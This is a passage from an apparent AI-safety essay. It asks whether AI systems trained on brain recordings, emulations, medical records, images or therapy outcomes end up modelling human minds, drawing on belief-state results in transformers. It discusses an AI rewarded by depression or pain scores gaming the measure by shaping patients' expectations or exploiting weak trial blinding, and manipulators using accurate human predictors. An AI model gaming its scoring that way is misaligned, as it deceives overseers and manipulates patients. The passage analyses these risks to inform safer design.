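Some critics say that Centaur predicts human choices without explaining them. One reply is titled *Centaur: A model without a theory*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), which cites that reply, discusses the limits of prediction as explanation in cognitive science. In Marr's terms, a model can produce the right outputs while scientists still don't know the computation or the algorithm. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it hardly matters for the no-human-models restriction. A manipulator needs to know which request will succeed, and he can learn that from an accurate predictor even if nobody can explain why the request works.

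Psych-101 contains an average of about 170 choices per person. An operator with enough computers could collect 10 million choices from the emulated woman alone. If each took five seconds, a thousand copies running at normal speed would finish in about 14 hours. A model trained on those choices would describe her much better than Centaur describes any one person, though it would be less useful for predicting other people.

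The AI safety company Conjecture wants to put human psychology into AI deliberately. Its *Cognitive Emulation* proposes systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture wants to copy human thought processes and explicitly rejects emulating physical brains or simulating neurons. Either neural networks or ordinary code could carry out these processes, as long as nothing unexplained happens underneath. In Marr's terms, Conjecture would reproduce the algorithm and leave the implementation open.

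Conjecture's reason for preferring cognitive emulation to brain emulation supports the separation argument. Conjecture regards an emulated brain as a black box that people would trust only because they trusted the copying process. A cognitive emulation is supposed to be understandable in itself, so that its builders can keep its abilities within the human range. The builders also hope to leave out most human emotions and values.

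Conjecture deliberately withheld most of the technical details, so it is hard to judge whether any of this would work. One reader asked for a concrete research path, and another complained that the proposal lacked a "how". But a working system would contain a model of humans by design. Conjecture's own test is whether cognitive emulations could replace the people in any larger scheme without much changing how the scheme behaves. A science-only AI would have to study how people think to build such a system, but it might help build a brain emulation without ever doing so.

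### Access to the emulation

A good emulation predicts the woman's behaviour about as well as anything could, so it counts as a human model if it is part of the AI system. The difficulty is deciding when it is part of the system.

Ownership is a poor test of whether an AI has a model of the person emulated. A laboratory might own both the emulation and the AI that traced the brain's wiring, but keep the emulation on a computer with no connection to the AI, which would then learn nothing about the person from it. An AI could also question someone else's emulation over the internet.

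The ability to query the emulation is a better test. An AI that can consult the emulated woman whenever it likes can usually act as if it knew her, without storing any facts about her. The kind of query matters, though. Injecting current into one simulated neuron and reading the voltage of another is an experiment on tissue, much like the one on the worms, whereas sending speech to the emulation's ears and recording its replies is a conversation. There is no sharp line between the two, since an AI that can stimulate enough of the auditory nerve can make the emulation hear words.

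Knowledge extracted from the emulation should count wherever it ends up. If an AI has trained a predictor on the woman's answers, disconnecting the AI from the emulation stops further questions but does not remove the predictor. The same is true if a person questions the emulation and gives the AI the transcripts.

An AI can therefore work on a model of the woman's neurons without having a model of her mind if it works at the level of cells and synapses, its developers score it on physiology, and it never receives her words or choices. It must also be unable to run the emulation itself. This last condition is hard to meet, because an AI that writes the simulation software needs only her connectome and enough computing power to run the emulation. As with the segmentation networks, the developers could confine the AI's work to mice, then run the finished software on the human connectome somewhere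 the AI can't reach.

A further condition is that the AI can't work out her psychology from the wiring alone. Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to do this. Jonas and Kording recommend processors as a testbed for the methods of neuroscience, and developers could also use them to test an AI. They could give it the transistor map of a chip it has never seen and ask what the chip does. If it found the registers and the adders, they would have less reason to assume that giving it a human connectome was safe.

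## How a system trained to predict brain activity can learn human cognition

A mechanistic simulation of the woman's brain contains only the equations that its builders wrote. A learned predictor is a neural network that is given recordings of brain activity but no equations. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the error in its predictions of that activity. The developers don't choose the network's internal variables, so training strengthens any variable that improves the predictions. If tracking a person's decisions improves the predictions, the network may learn to do so, even if its developers only wanted to forecast voltages.

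A laboratory could therefore break the no-human-models restriction without anyone deciding to model a mind. How likely this is depends on the network's inputs, what it is trained to predict, and whether it has already learned about people from text.

### The compression argument

Suppose electrodes record 100 neurons in a woman's prefrontal cortex while she decides which of two glasses to pick up. A complete simulation of her brain would compute the next moment from the current state of every neuron. That state would include her decision, so the program wouldn't need a separate variable for it. A system trained to predict the recordings has data from only those 100 neurons, but their activity also depends on many unrecorded neurons, so the system needs something to stand in for them.

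A decision is a good stand-in for a detailed history of neural activity because it can affect a great many neurons for several seconds and takes less space to represent. If the recording shows whether each of 100 neurons fired in each hundredth of a second, one second of history has 10,000 yes-or-no entries and $2^{10{,}000}$ possible versions. No network can learn a separate prediction for each version. It has to group histories that lead to similar futures, and "she is about to reach for the left glass" may describe one of the most useful groups.

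The argument makes mental variables likely candidates for what a network learns, but not the only ones. Drowsiness, breathing and heartbeat also affect many neurons at once, and a network would probably learn those first if they explained more of the activity. The network's variables also may not match our words for mental states. For example, one variable might combine a decision with the effort of holding still.

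In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) discuss "digital twins", networks that learn to imitate recorded brain responses. They place digital twins of the senses at Marr's algorithmic level and detailed biophysical simulations at the implementational level. They also consider simulating a human mind by training networks on both brain activity and behaviour and giving them virtual bodies. They hope AI could inherit whatever makes people safe, which requires learning how people work.

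### A hidden decision

In a simple example, a neuron's firing depends on a decision that the recording doesn't show. The decision is either "left" or "right" and switches with probability 0.1 at each time step. The neuron fires with probability 0.8 while the decision is "right" and 0.2 while it is "left". The predictor's only input is whether the neuron fired at each step, and it must output the probability that the neuron will fire at the next step.

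Let $p$ be the probability, given everything seen so far, that the decision is "right" at the coming step. The probability of a spike is then

$$q=0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.2+0.6p$$

At even odds, $p=0.5$ and $q=0.5$. If the neuron fires, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "right" to $0.8\times0.5/0.5=0.8$. The decision may switch before the next step, which lowers that probability to $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. The probability of another spike is therefore $0.2+0.6\times0.74=0.644$.

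Repeating the calculation for two steps gives four cases.

| What the neuron did (earlier step first) | Probability of "right" at the next step | Probability of a spike |
|---|---|---|
| Spike, spike | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| Silence, spike | 0.567 | 0.540 |
| Spike, silence | 0.433 | 0.460 |
| Silence, silence | 0.165 | 0.299 |

The first two histories both end in a spike but lead to different predictions, so a predictor that stores only the latest step can't get both right. A predictor doesn't need to store the whole history, though, because $p$ contains everything in a recording of any length that helps to predict the future.

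Solving the first equation for $p$ gives $p=(q-0.2)/0.6$. If a network correctly outputs 0.644, anyone who knows the neuron's firing rates can calculate that the probability of "right" is 0.74. The network may store this number in another form, but an optimal predictor must contain an equivalent quantity.

The spikes alone don't show that the hidden variable concerns left and right. The network has learned a variable with two values, which could also describe a gland that switches on and off, or a loose electrode. But an experimenter who notes which way the animal turned on a few trials can work out which value means "right" and then use the variable to predict the animal's choices. Removing the labels from a recording therefore gives only weak protection.

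### Belief states inside transformers

The example is a special case of a result from computational mechanics. To predict as well as possible, a system must distinguish any two pasts that imply different probabilities for the future. If hidden states produce the data, it can do this by keeping a probability for each hidden state. Together these probabilities are called a belief state, a technical term that doesn't imply that the system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

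Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update rule as

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

Here $\eta$ is the belief state as a row of probabilities. The matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability that a process in the first produces the observation $x$ and moves to the second. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the neuron, with "right" listed first, a spike gives

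$$(0.5,\ 0.5)\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.08\\0.02&0.18\end{pmatrix}=(0.37,\ 0.13)$$

Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives 0.74 for "right" and 0.26 for "left", as before.

The theorem applies to ideal predictors, and many different hidden mechanisms can produce the same data. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn beliefs about the smallest mechanism that could produce the data. To test this, they generated strings using three different symbols from a process with three hidden states. They then trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol without showing it the states. With three states, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal.

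They then took the 64 numbers in the network's final layer after each string and used linear regression to map them to the ideal observer's beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, which appeared gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the strings also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which string, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression hadn't just forced the data into the expected shape.

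Another process produced two random bits and then their exclusive-or, the rule that linked the two synapses to tea and coffee. An ideal observer of this process moves among 36 beliefs, several of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer still represented such beliefs differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). Training a network to predict one step ahead can therefore teach it distinctions that matter only for later steps.

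These processes had three to five hidden states, and the experiment didn't show that the network used its belief states. Later studies address some of these limits. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how a transformer's attention mechanism changes the ideal update rule. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues ran five hidden processes at once and combined their outputs into a single symbol. Tracking the joint possibilities would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10, and the trained networks used about 10. Early in training, the networks tended to track the processes separately even when the processes depended on each other and separate tracking lost some accuracy. If this carries over to brain data, a network might represent a person's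 decision separately from other processes, which would make the decision easier for an overseer to find and for anyone else to exploit.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents, each reacting to what the other had just done. The transformer held a separate belief about each agent's hidden state, which a linear probe recovered with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent with a belief from a different history, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, so the transformer was using the belief. The intervention didn't work on every process they tried.

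They also proved that any joint process can be described as agents in a feedback loop, so being able to describe neurons this way is little evidence that a network will learn to do so. A network has a reason to learn the description only if it is shorter than the alternatives. Ehrlich and colleagues add that merging fine details of the agents' behaviour into coarser categories can destroy this advantage, which is a concern for brain scans that average over huge numbers of cells.

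Evidence from realistic data is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its wording. The variable kept its value about 95% of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbouring value on a ring. A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained on about 102 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this text, tracked the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It identified the current value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. But a control network scored an $R^2$ of 0.41 after training on text where the variable jumped to any other value at random. Most of the transformer's score therefore came from recognising how each value affects the wording, and about 0.08 came from learning how the variable moves.

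*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched a full-size language model, Gemma-2-9B, for groups of features arranged like belief states. Of 13 candidate groups, 5 passed a test of whether the features' combined position predicted the next word better than any single feature did. None of the three randomly assembled comparison groups passed according to the results table, but one did according to its caption. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

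So small networks learn belief states when hidden states produce their data, and at least some of them use what they learn. None of these networks was trained on brain activity. The theorem applies to neural spikes as much as to words, but a real brain has far more hidden states than any network could track, and a network that can only approximate them may leave out the ones we would call thoughts.

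### A model of mouse visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained one of the largest networks for predicting the activity of single neurons. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice watching videos. They trained the network's shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. For a new mouse, they froze the core and fitted only the parts that adapt the network to an individual animal.

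The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the correlation a perfect model could achieve given the noise, so the maximum is 1. With the shared core, the model needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching video to exceed a median score of 0.65, while networks trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The model also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, although its training videos included neither.

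For each neuron, the network stores 512 weights that describe which visual features drive it. A simple classifier using only these weights could tell which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could also sort neurons into 11 anatomical types with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing. The network had never received any anatomical data. In related studies of the MICrONS mouse, the weights helped predict which neurons connect to each other.

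This supports a modest form of the compression argument, since the network learned facts it wasn't trained to predict, though those facts concern anatomy. Wang and colleagues don't report a variable for anything the mice wanted or decided, and the network's inputs make one unlikely. It receives the video and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed on a treadmill. It never receives past neural activity, so it can't infer a hidden decision from earlier spikes, as the predictor in the left-or-right example does.

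The model doesn't have to infer how alert the mouse is either, because its inputs include pupil size and running speed, which indicate alertness. Removing the module that handles these two inputs reduced accuracy by only 2.8%, so knowing the inner state they reflect improves predictions only slightly when a mouse passively watches videos. The effect could be much larger in other brain areas, or in a mouse that has to make a choice.

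### Meta's models of human brain scans

Meta's TRIBE models make similar predictions for people. They predict functional MRI (fMRI) signals, which track changes in blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which took in a film's picture, sound and dialogue and predicted the viewer's brain responses. This version won a 2025 competition for such models. Combining the three inputs improved predictions most in the high-level brain areas that bring different kinds of information together.

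d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, present TRIBE v2. They trained it on about 452 hours of scans from 25 people, four of whom had watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and several films. They tested it on another 695 people. On the best-quality test data, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice as well as the typical participant's own scan did. After further training on up to an hour of a new person's scans, it also predicted that person's responses better.

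The model reproduced the results of several classic experiments when researchers simulated them. It predicted stronger responses to faces in the brain area known for recognising them. It also predicted different responses to sentences about emotional and physical pain in two regions where real scans show a difference. When the researchers split the model's final layer into independent components, the top five closely resembled known brain networks, including the language network and the default mode network, which is most active when people's attention turns inward.

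Those components are maps of which parts of the cortex respond together. They show that the model has learned how human brains are organised, and the pain result suggests that it captures some of how people take in meaning. Neither amounts to a model of what someone will do. Like the mouse model, TRIBE v2 predicts the brain's response from the stimulus, without using the viewer's earlier brain activity as input. If one viewer is absorbed in the plot and another is worrying about rent, it cannot distinguish them. d'Ascoli and colleagues say that it treats the brain as a passive observer, which they describe as a fundamental limitation, and that it does not yet model the brain as producing behaviour.

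*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) looked for a link between a TRIBE model's predictions and behaviour. It reduced the predictions to one number per second, the overall strength of the response across the cortex, and compared it with which parts of videos people replay. It found no link. This is weak evidence that the model contains nothing about behaviour, because averaging over more than 20,000 points on the cortex discards nearly all of the predicted pattern.

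### Separating brain data from pretraining

TRIBE v2 is trained on brain scans, but it processes text, sound and video through three existing networks, one for each, whose weights stay fixed during training. The text network is Llama 3.2, a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Llama already contains models of humans by any reasonable definition, so a developer who found knowledge of emotion inside TRIBE v2 couldn't conclude that it came from the scans.

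d'Ascoli and colleagues did run one informative comparison. They gave the same three sets of features to a simpler, linear model and trained it on the same scans, and TRIBE v2 predicted responses significantly better. The scans therefore taught the larger network something about how the brain combines sights, sounds and words over time. Whether this includes any psychology that Llama lacked is a separate question, which prediction scores can't answer.

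The overlap is worst in the areas where a brain predictor has the most cognition to learn, because there it depends most on a network that learned about people in separate training. When the researchers trained versions of the model on one kind of input at a time, text gave the lowest average score, but it was the best input for language areas and for large parts of the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and judgement.

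A cleaner test would use conditional usable information, which accounts for both a reader's limits and background facts. Let $B$ be the pretrained features, $X$ the internal state of the trained brain predictor, and $Y$ the same people's choices in some task. Then $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y\mid B)$ measures how much the brain data added to what the pretrained features already offered for predicting $Y$. If it were near zero, training on scans would have done little extra harm, though the system would still contain Llama's information about people.

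A science-only AI couldn't use Llama, so it would need predictors that learn from neural data alone. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* calls this the data-driven approach, as opposed to the task-driven approach of using features from another network. It cites a study in which pretrained weights helped little and says that the best mouse model at the time was data-driven. Wang and colleagues also trained their whole network on neural recordings. Developers of a science-only AI might therefore lose little accuracy in predicting mouse vision by avoiding pretrained networks. They would probably lose much more in human language areas, because scans of 25 people can hardly replace the large body of text a language model learns from.

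### Decoding decisions and behaviour

A system can learn cognition from brain recordings only to the extent that the recordings reflect it. Neuroscientists test this with decoders, which use neural activity to predict something about the animal or person, such as a choice. The simplest decoder is a weighted sum of firing rates.

Suppose an animal's decision is $d=+1$ for "right" and $-1$ for "left", and it also remembers whether a tone was high ($m=+1$) or low ($m=-1$). Two neurons fire at the rates

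$$r_1=10+4d+3m,\qquad r_2=10+3d-4m$$

Both respond to both variables, so neither is a "decision neuron". But

$$4(r_1-10)+3(r_2-10)=25d$$

and the memory drops out. Another pair of weights, 3 and −4, gives $25m$ and removes the decision. The two variables lie along perpendicular directions in a space that has one axis for each neuron.

*The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that real brains can keep sensory, memory, decision and movement signals separate in roughly this way, even when single neurons mix them. It covers several ways to find these directions. In regression, researchers fit each neuron's firing to the known choice and use the coefficients as weights. Demixed principal component analysis looks for directions that explain much of the activity and each vary mainly with one known variable. Other models estimate hidden variables on single trials, which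 is closest to what a trained predictor might do on its own.

Recording more neurons makes decoding easier. In the left-or-right example, guessing from one neuron at a single step gives the right decision 80% of the time. With five such neurons firing independently, a majority vote gets it right 94% of the time. D'Ascoli and colleagues cite decoders that reconstruct words or images from human brain activity, and speech prostheses also depend on this kind of decoding.

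Most of these methods need labels, because researchers fit the weights using the animal's known choices. The methods' success shows that the recording contains the decision in a usable form, but a network trained on the recording without labels may still fail to learn it. If a decoder can extract an upcoming choice from the activity that a network *predicts*, however, then by the data processing inequality, the network's inputs and internal state must already contain information about the choice.

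### When the data give no reason to learn cognition

Training doesn't reward a network for learning about decisions that make no difference to its predictions. Dead tissue is the clearest case, because it has no activity to predict. A living slice of cortex in a dish has activity but no body, senses or decisions to make, so a predictor trained on it would presumably learn how cells respond and connect. An anaesthetised brain probably falls between the slice and an awake brain. Its visual neurons may still respond to a moving bar, but there should be few decisions or plans to infer.

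Predicting only a short time ahead gives limited protection against a network learning to track slow mental states. A neuron's voltage a millisecond from now depends mostly on its voltage now, and a decision that lasts several seconds barely changes the forecast. But the transformers trained by Shai and colleagues predicted only one step ahead and still kept information that mattered later. How far back the network can see matters more. In the left-or-right example, a predictor that ignores the past needs 1 bit per step to record what the neuron did. Remembering one step reduces this by about 0.06 bits, two steps by 0.08, and the entire past by roughly 0.09. A developer who wants to discourage a network from tracking slow mental states should therefore limit its memory as well as its forecasting range, and accept some loss of accuracy.

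Noise can remove most of the benefit of remembering a spike. Suppose the neuron fired with probability 0.55 under "right" and 0.45 under "left". One spike would raise the probability of "right" only to 0.55, and remembering it would save about 0.00005 bits on the next prediction, over a thousand times less than before. A network trained on a short recording of that neuron would almost certainly not learn to remember the spike. Averaging over thousands of such neurons restores the signal, and more data also does so to some extent. Each token in Jerpelea's text carried only faint evidence about the planted variable, but the network had about 102 million tokens. TRIBE v2 learned from about 1.6 million seconds of scans.

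A system that forecasts awake people's brain activity from their own earlier activity, while they talk and make choices, would have few of these protections. ZAPBench already sets this kind of forecasting task for zebrafish. For people, the main obstacle is the supply of recordings. More would probably help, since TRIBE v2's accuracy was still rising steadily with the hours of scans per person when d'Ascoli and colleagues ran out of data.

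## Designing therapies from human physiological data

Biomedical research covers subjects as different as the shape of a protein and a patient's feelings of hopelessness. An AI working on these problems can learn about people from its training data, which may reflect how patients live and think. It can also learn about them through its objective, if developers score it on something that depends on what patients say. The table orders biomedical targets roughly by how much their data and objectives involve mental life.

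| Target | Typical data | How researchers measure success |
|---|---|---|
| Protein shape and drug binding | Amino-acid sequences, positions of atoms | Distance between predicted and measured atoms |
| Response of cells | Gene activity in cultured cells | Gene activity after a drug or genetic change |
| Function of an organ | Scans, electrical recordings | Heart rhythm, blood flow, blood pressure |
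| Course of a person's health | Diagnoses, age, habits | Later diagnoses and death |
| Pain and depression | Anything from molecules to interviews | Patients' answers |
| Lost speech | Activity of the motor cortex | Whether the words are the ones the patient meant |

### Molecules, cells and hearts

Shah's example from protein science is AlphaFold. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured and a much larger collection of amino-acid sequences. Its median score in that year's international prediction contest was about 92 out of 100. A later version also predicts where a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein. Training rewards the system for placing atoms close to their measured positions, and knowing how people behave wouldn't help with that.

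Models of cell response need slightly more human material. GEARS, a neural network that Stanford researchers published in 2023, predicts how a cell's gene activity changes when experimenters switch genes on or off. Some of its training data come from K562, a line of cells descended from one woman's leukaemia. GEARS identified the strongest interactions between pairs of genes about twice as well as earlier methods, though Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found in 2025 that it and several similar networks did no better than very simple formulas. The cells carry the woman's genome, and genes have some statistical connection with temperament, but a network can't learn that connection from one person's genome because it has no others to compare. It could learn it if a laboratory supplied cells from thousands of donors and notes on how each of them lived.

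Heart models use data from individual patients. In ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, a wave of electricity often circles through scarred muscle. If doctors can find the tissue that sustains the circuit, they can destroy it with a wire threaded into the heart, a treatment called catheter ablation. *AI in the EP lab* describes how engineers build a model of one patient's heart to help find that tissue. The engineers outline the chambers and scars on a CT or MRI scan, turn the outlines into a three-dimensional mesh, and set how electricity spreads through each part. They then stimulate the simulated heart in different places, see where circuits form, and test where ablation would stop them.

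According to *From polygenic risk to digital twins*, a retrospective study found that computational heart models picked ablation sites matching those doctors had identified in the clinic, and researchers are now testing the models before procedures. *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* reports close agreement between simulated and recorded heart traces, but the best match required allowing for errors in reconstructing the scar.

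A heart model requires data on the scar and the electrical properties of muscle, but not on the patient's character, even where the data contain a clue to it. Zhang, Prakosa and colleagues (2025), in *Genotype-specific Digital Twins for Arrhythmia Ablation Targeting in Arrhythmogenic Right Ventricular Cardiomyopathy*, built heart models for an inherited disease that mostly affects young athletic people. The diagnosis therefore suggests that a patient is athletic, but the simulation computes the same currents whether or not she is.

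### What a medical history records

People's decisions influence a medical history much more than they influence a heart scan. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a small language model adapted to medical histories. The model treats each diagnosis as a word and a life as a sequence of words. It uses a person's past diagnoses and their age at each, plus their sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, to predict which diagnosis will come next and when. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study, and it covers more than 1,000 diseases.

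The usual score for such predictions is the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who gets the disease than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged 0.76 when comparing people of the same sex and similar age, falling to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It scored 0.67 on Danish records without retraining. These scores are useful for planning health services but leave a lot of uncertainty about any one person. When Shmatko and colleagues used the model to simulate people's lives from the age of 60, it got 17% of diagnoses right in the first year, compared with 12–13% for a method that used only age and sex.

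Shmatko and colleagues deliberately didn't train Delphi-2M to predict smoking or drinking. But its inputs include both, and even a record that omitted them would reveal a good deal. Suppose that 10% of people smoke and that smokers are ten times as likely as others to develop a certain lung disease. Among people with the disease, the share of smokers is

$$\frac{0.1\times10}{0.1\times10+0.9\times1}\approx 53\%$$

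Knowing a single diagnosis has raised the probability that someone smokes from 10% to 53%. Other entries in a medical record are clues to sexual behaviour, dangerous hobbies or heavy drinking. The record also depends on when patients decided to see a doctor, and a list of prescriptions can show whether they got refills.

Some patterns in a medical history come from record-keeping. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicted rates about ten times higher for people who already had other hospital records. Part of this difference may be real, since ill people go to hospital, but Shmatko and colleagues attribute much of it to missing data, because the Biobank didn't have hospital records for everyone. The network's training didn't separate facts about disease from facts about how institutions collect data, since both improved its predictions.

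Delphi-2M also models mental illness. In its predictions, having one mental disorder raises the rate of others, and this effect was still apparent ten years later. Shmatko and colleagues mention earlier transformers that predicted self-harm from health records, and one that predicted self-esteem. Predicting that someone will be diagnosed with depression partly involves predicting how they will feel and whether they will ask for help, so Delphi-2M contains a human model in the report's broad sense, though a crude one. A manipulator could use it to find vulnerable people but not to work out what to say to them.

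Future versions of Delphi-2M could be less crude. Shmatko and colleagues suggest adding prescriptions and data from wearable devices, and they expect later models could use doctors' free-text notes. Those notes contain patients' fears and excuses in ordinary language, so using them would make a medical AI much more like a chatbot. Replacing real patients with artificial ones wouldn't do much to avoid modeling humans. A version of Delphi-2M trained only on histories generated by the original scored 0.74. This may protect individuals' privacy, but the artificial histories are useful because they preserve the population's patterns, including any links between habits and disease.

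### Personal traits in medical images

A developer might respond by discarding the histories and training only on scans and X-rays, but this may remove less personal information than it seems to. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. Radiologists generally assume they can't tell a patient's race from such images, but the networks did so with an AUC of 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

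The team then looked for an explanation. Body mass alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65, while the X-ray networks scored above 0.95. The networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, so the information wasn't confined to one part of the body. They still did well after filtering had removed so much of the image that people could no longer recognise any anatomy.

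It isn't clear how far this extends to other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested this on ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, but they predicted race less well and did worse on data from other hospitals. The study suggests they relied on confounders, meaning other characteristics that happen to differ between racial groups in the data. Gichoya and colleagues found that the confounders they tested didn't fully explain their results, but they couldn't identify what else their networks were using.

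A patient's race reveals little about what she wants or how she will decide. Habits and feelings are closer to what the restriction forbids, and medical images carry some information about those too. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites networks that use a photograph of the retina to predict whether someone smokes, and an X-ray of the knee to predict how much pain a patient experiences.

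All these networks were trained with labels for the trait they were predicting. As with decoders of brain activity, a network trained for another purpose, such as finding pneumonia, might not learn that trait. But experts looked at chest X-rays for decades without noticing that they contained information about such traits. This is more worrying for a science-only AI, because it means a developer can't certify a dataset as impersonal by having a radiologist look through it.

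### Blood pressure and depression scores

A laboratory could remove all behavioural data and still reward an AI for learning about people. For example, it could ask an AI to propose drugs that lower blood pressure, test them on patients, and score the AI by the average change in pressure. To do well, the AI needs to understand blood vessels, kidneys and hormones. The score requires no behavioural data, because a cuff can measure blood pressure even in an unconscious patient.

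Psychology still has some effect on the measurement. Some people's blood pressure rises when a doctor takes it, so a drug that calmed them would look more effective than it is. A laboratory can largely fix this with a portable monitor that takes readings day and night, which leaves the AI little to gain from understanding why doctors make people nervous.

If a depression score replaces the cuff reading, the AI is rewarded for lowering that score. On the Hamilton scale, which is common in drug trials, an interviewer asks about mood, guilt, sleep and other symptoms and converts the answers into points. The AI could lower the score by changing the brain's chemistry, but also by changing what patients expect.

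Trials of antidepressants give an idea of how much patients improve on placebo. *Placebo effects in randomized trials of pharmacological and neurostimulation interventions* reports that patients with major depression improved by 1.10 standard deviations on placebo, 1.49 on medication, and 0.80 on sham brain stimulation, from a device that only appeared to treat them. A standard deviation measures how widely patients' scores vary. *Placebo effect in the treatment with antidepressants*, a German review, cites an estimate that placebo groups improve 71–81% as much as drug groups, depending on the type of drug. *Hype or hope?* gives a similar range, 62–82%, and cites a meta-analysis suggesting that only about 15% of trial participants benefit from antidepressants beyond the placebo response.

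These figures overstate the effect of expectation, because people tend to join trials when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved without treatment. But suppose only half of the 1.10 comes from expectation and the attention patients receive. That half is 0.55, while the medication adds $1.49-1.10=0.39$. Increasing the 0.55 by a fifth would add 0.11, as much as making the drug's own effect 28% stronger.

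The AI could influence patients' expectations in many ways if it also writes the leaflet, sets the appointment schedule or designs an app to go with the tablets. *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators* pooled 32 studies with 5,311 participants and found that digital placebos improved anxiety scores by 0.28 standard deviations, or 0.24 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. So software can produce some placebo response without a drug.

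The standard remedy is to score the AI on the difference between drug and placebo in a blinded trial, where neither patients nor interviewers know who received which. Expectation then improves both groups' scores, so its effect mostly cancels out. The German review puts the remaining difference at only 0.30 standard deviations, or about 2.5 points on the Hamilton scale. Researchers usually want a difference of more than 4 to 6 points before they call it clinically relevant.

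With a target that small, an AI could gain a lot from a minor flaw in the blinding. Suppose a compound causes dry mouth, so many patients guess that they have the real drug, and the guess improves their scores by 0.1. That increases the measured advantage by a third. An AI that controls only the molecule could find such compounds by trial and error, without any concept of patients' expectations. A more capable AI would do better with a psychological model that predicts which sensations patients notice and how they interpret them.

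Kumar and Garrabrant's transit designer had the same incentive, because the developers also judged it by people's verdicts. In therapy design, though, fooling the judges does some good, since a depressed man who feels better because he expected to has still improved. A psychiatrist might reasonably welcome this. But the restriction exists to prevent an AI from learning how to change what people say about their own minds, and a depression score directly rewards it for doing so. Pain scores have the same problem, since patients usually rate their own pain.

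### Decoding intended speech

Some treatments for paralysis require very little knowledge of the mind. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man known as T15, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he imagines moving his hand, a decoder moves a cursor on his computer. Calibration takes less than a minute on a typical day. The decoder represents his intention only as a direction, a speed and a click.

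The same electrodes also let T15 speak, and speech is the most clearly mental target in the table. As he tries to say a sentence, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound, or phoneme, he is attempting. It chooses among the 39 phonemes of American English, silence and a blank. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a 125,000-word vocabulary, and a synthesiser can read the result aloud in a copy of his former voice.

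The system needs the language model because the phonemes are unreliable. If the network can't tell whether someone attempted "b" or "p", the recording alone won't settle whether they ate a pear or a bear, but a model of what people usually say will. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reports that for an earlier participant, T12, the network got 19.7% of phonemes wrong and the whole system got 23.8% of words wrong. Reprocessing the results with a better language model cut the word errors by more than a quarter, to 17.4%, although the phoneme errors stayed the same. In Khanday (2026), *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, a decoder with no external language model got nearly one character in four wrong.

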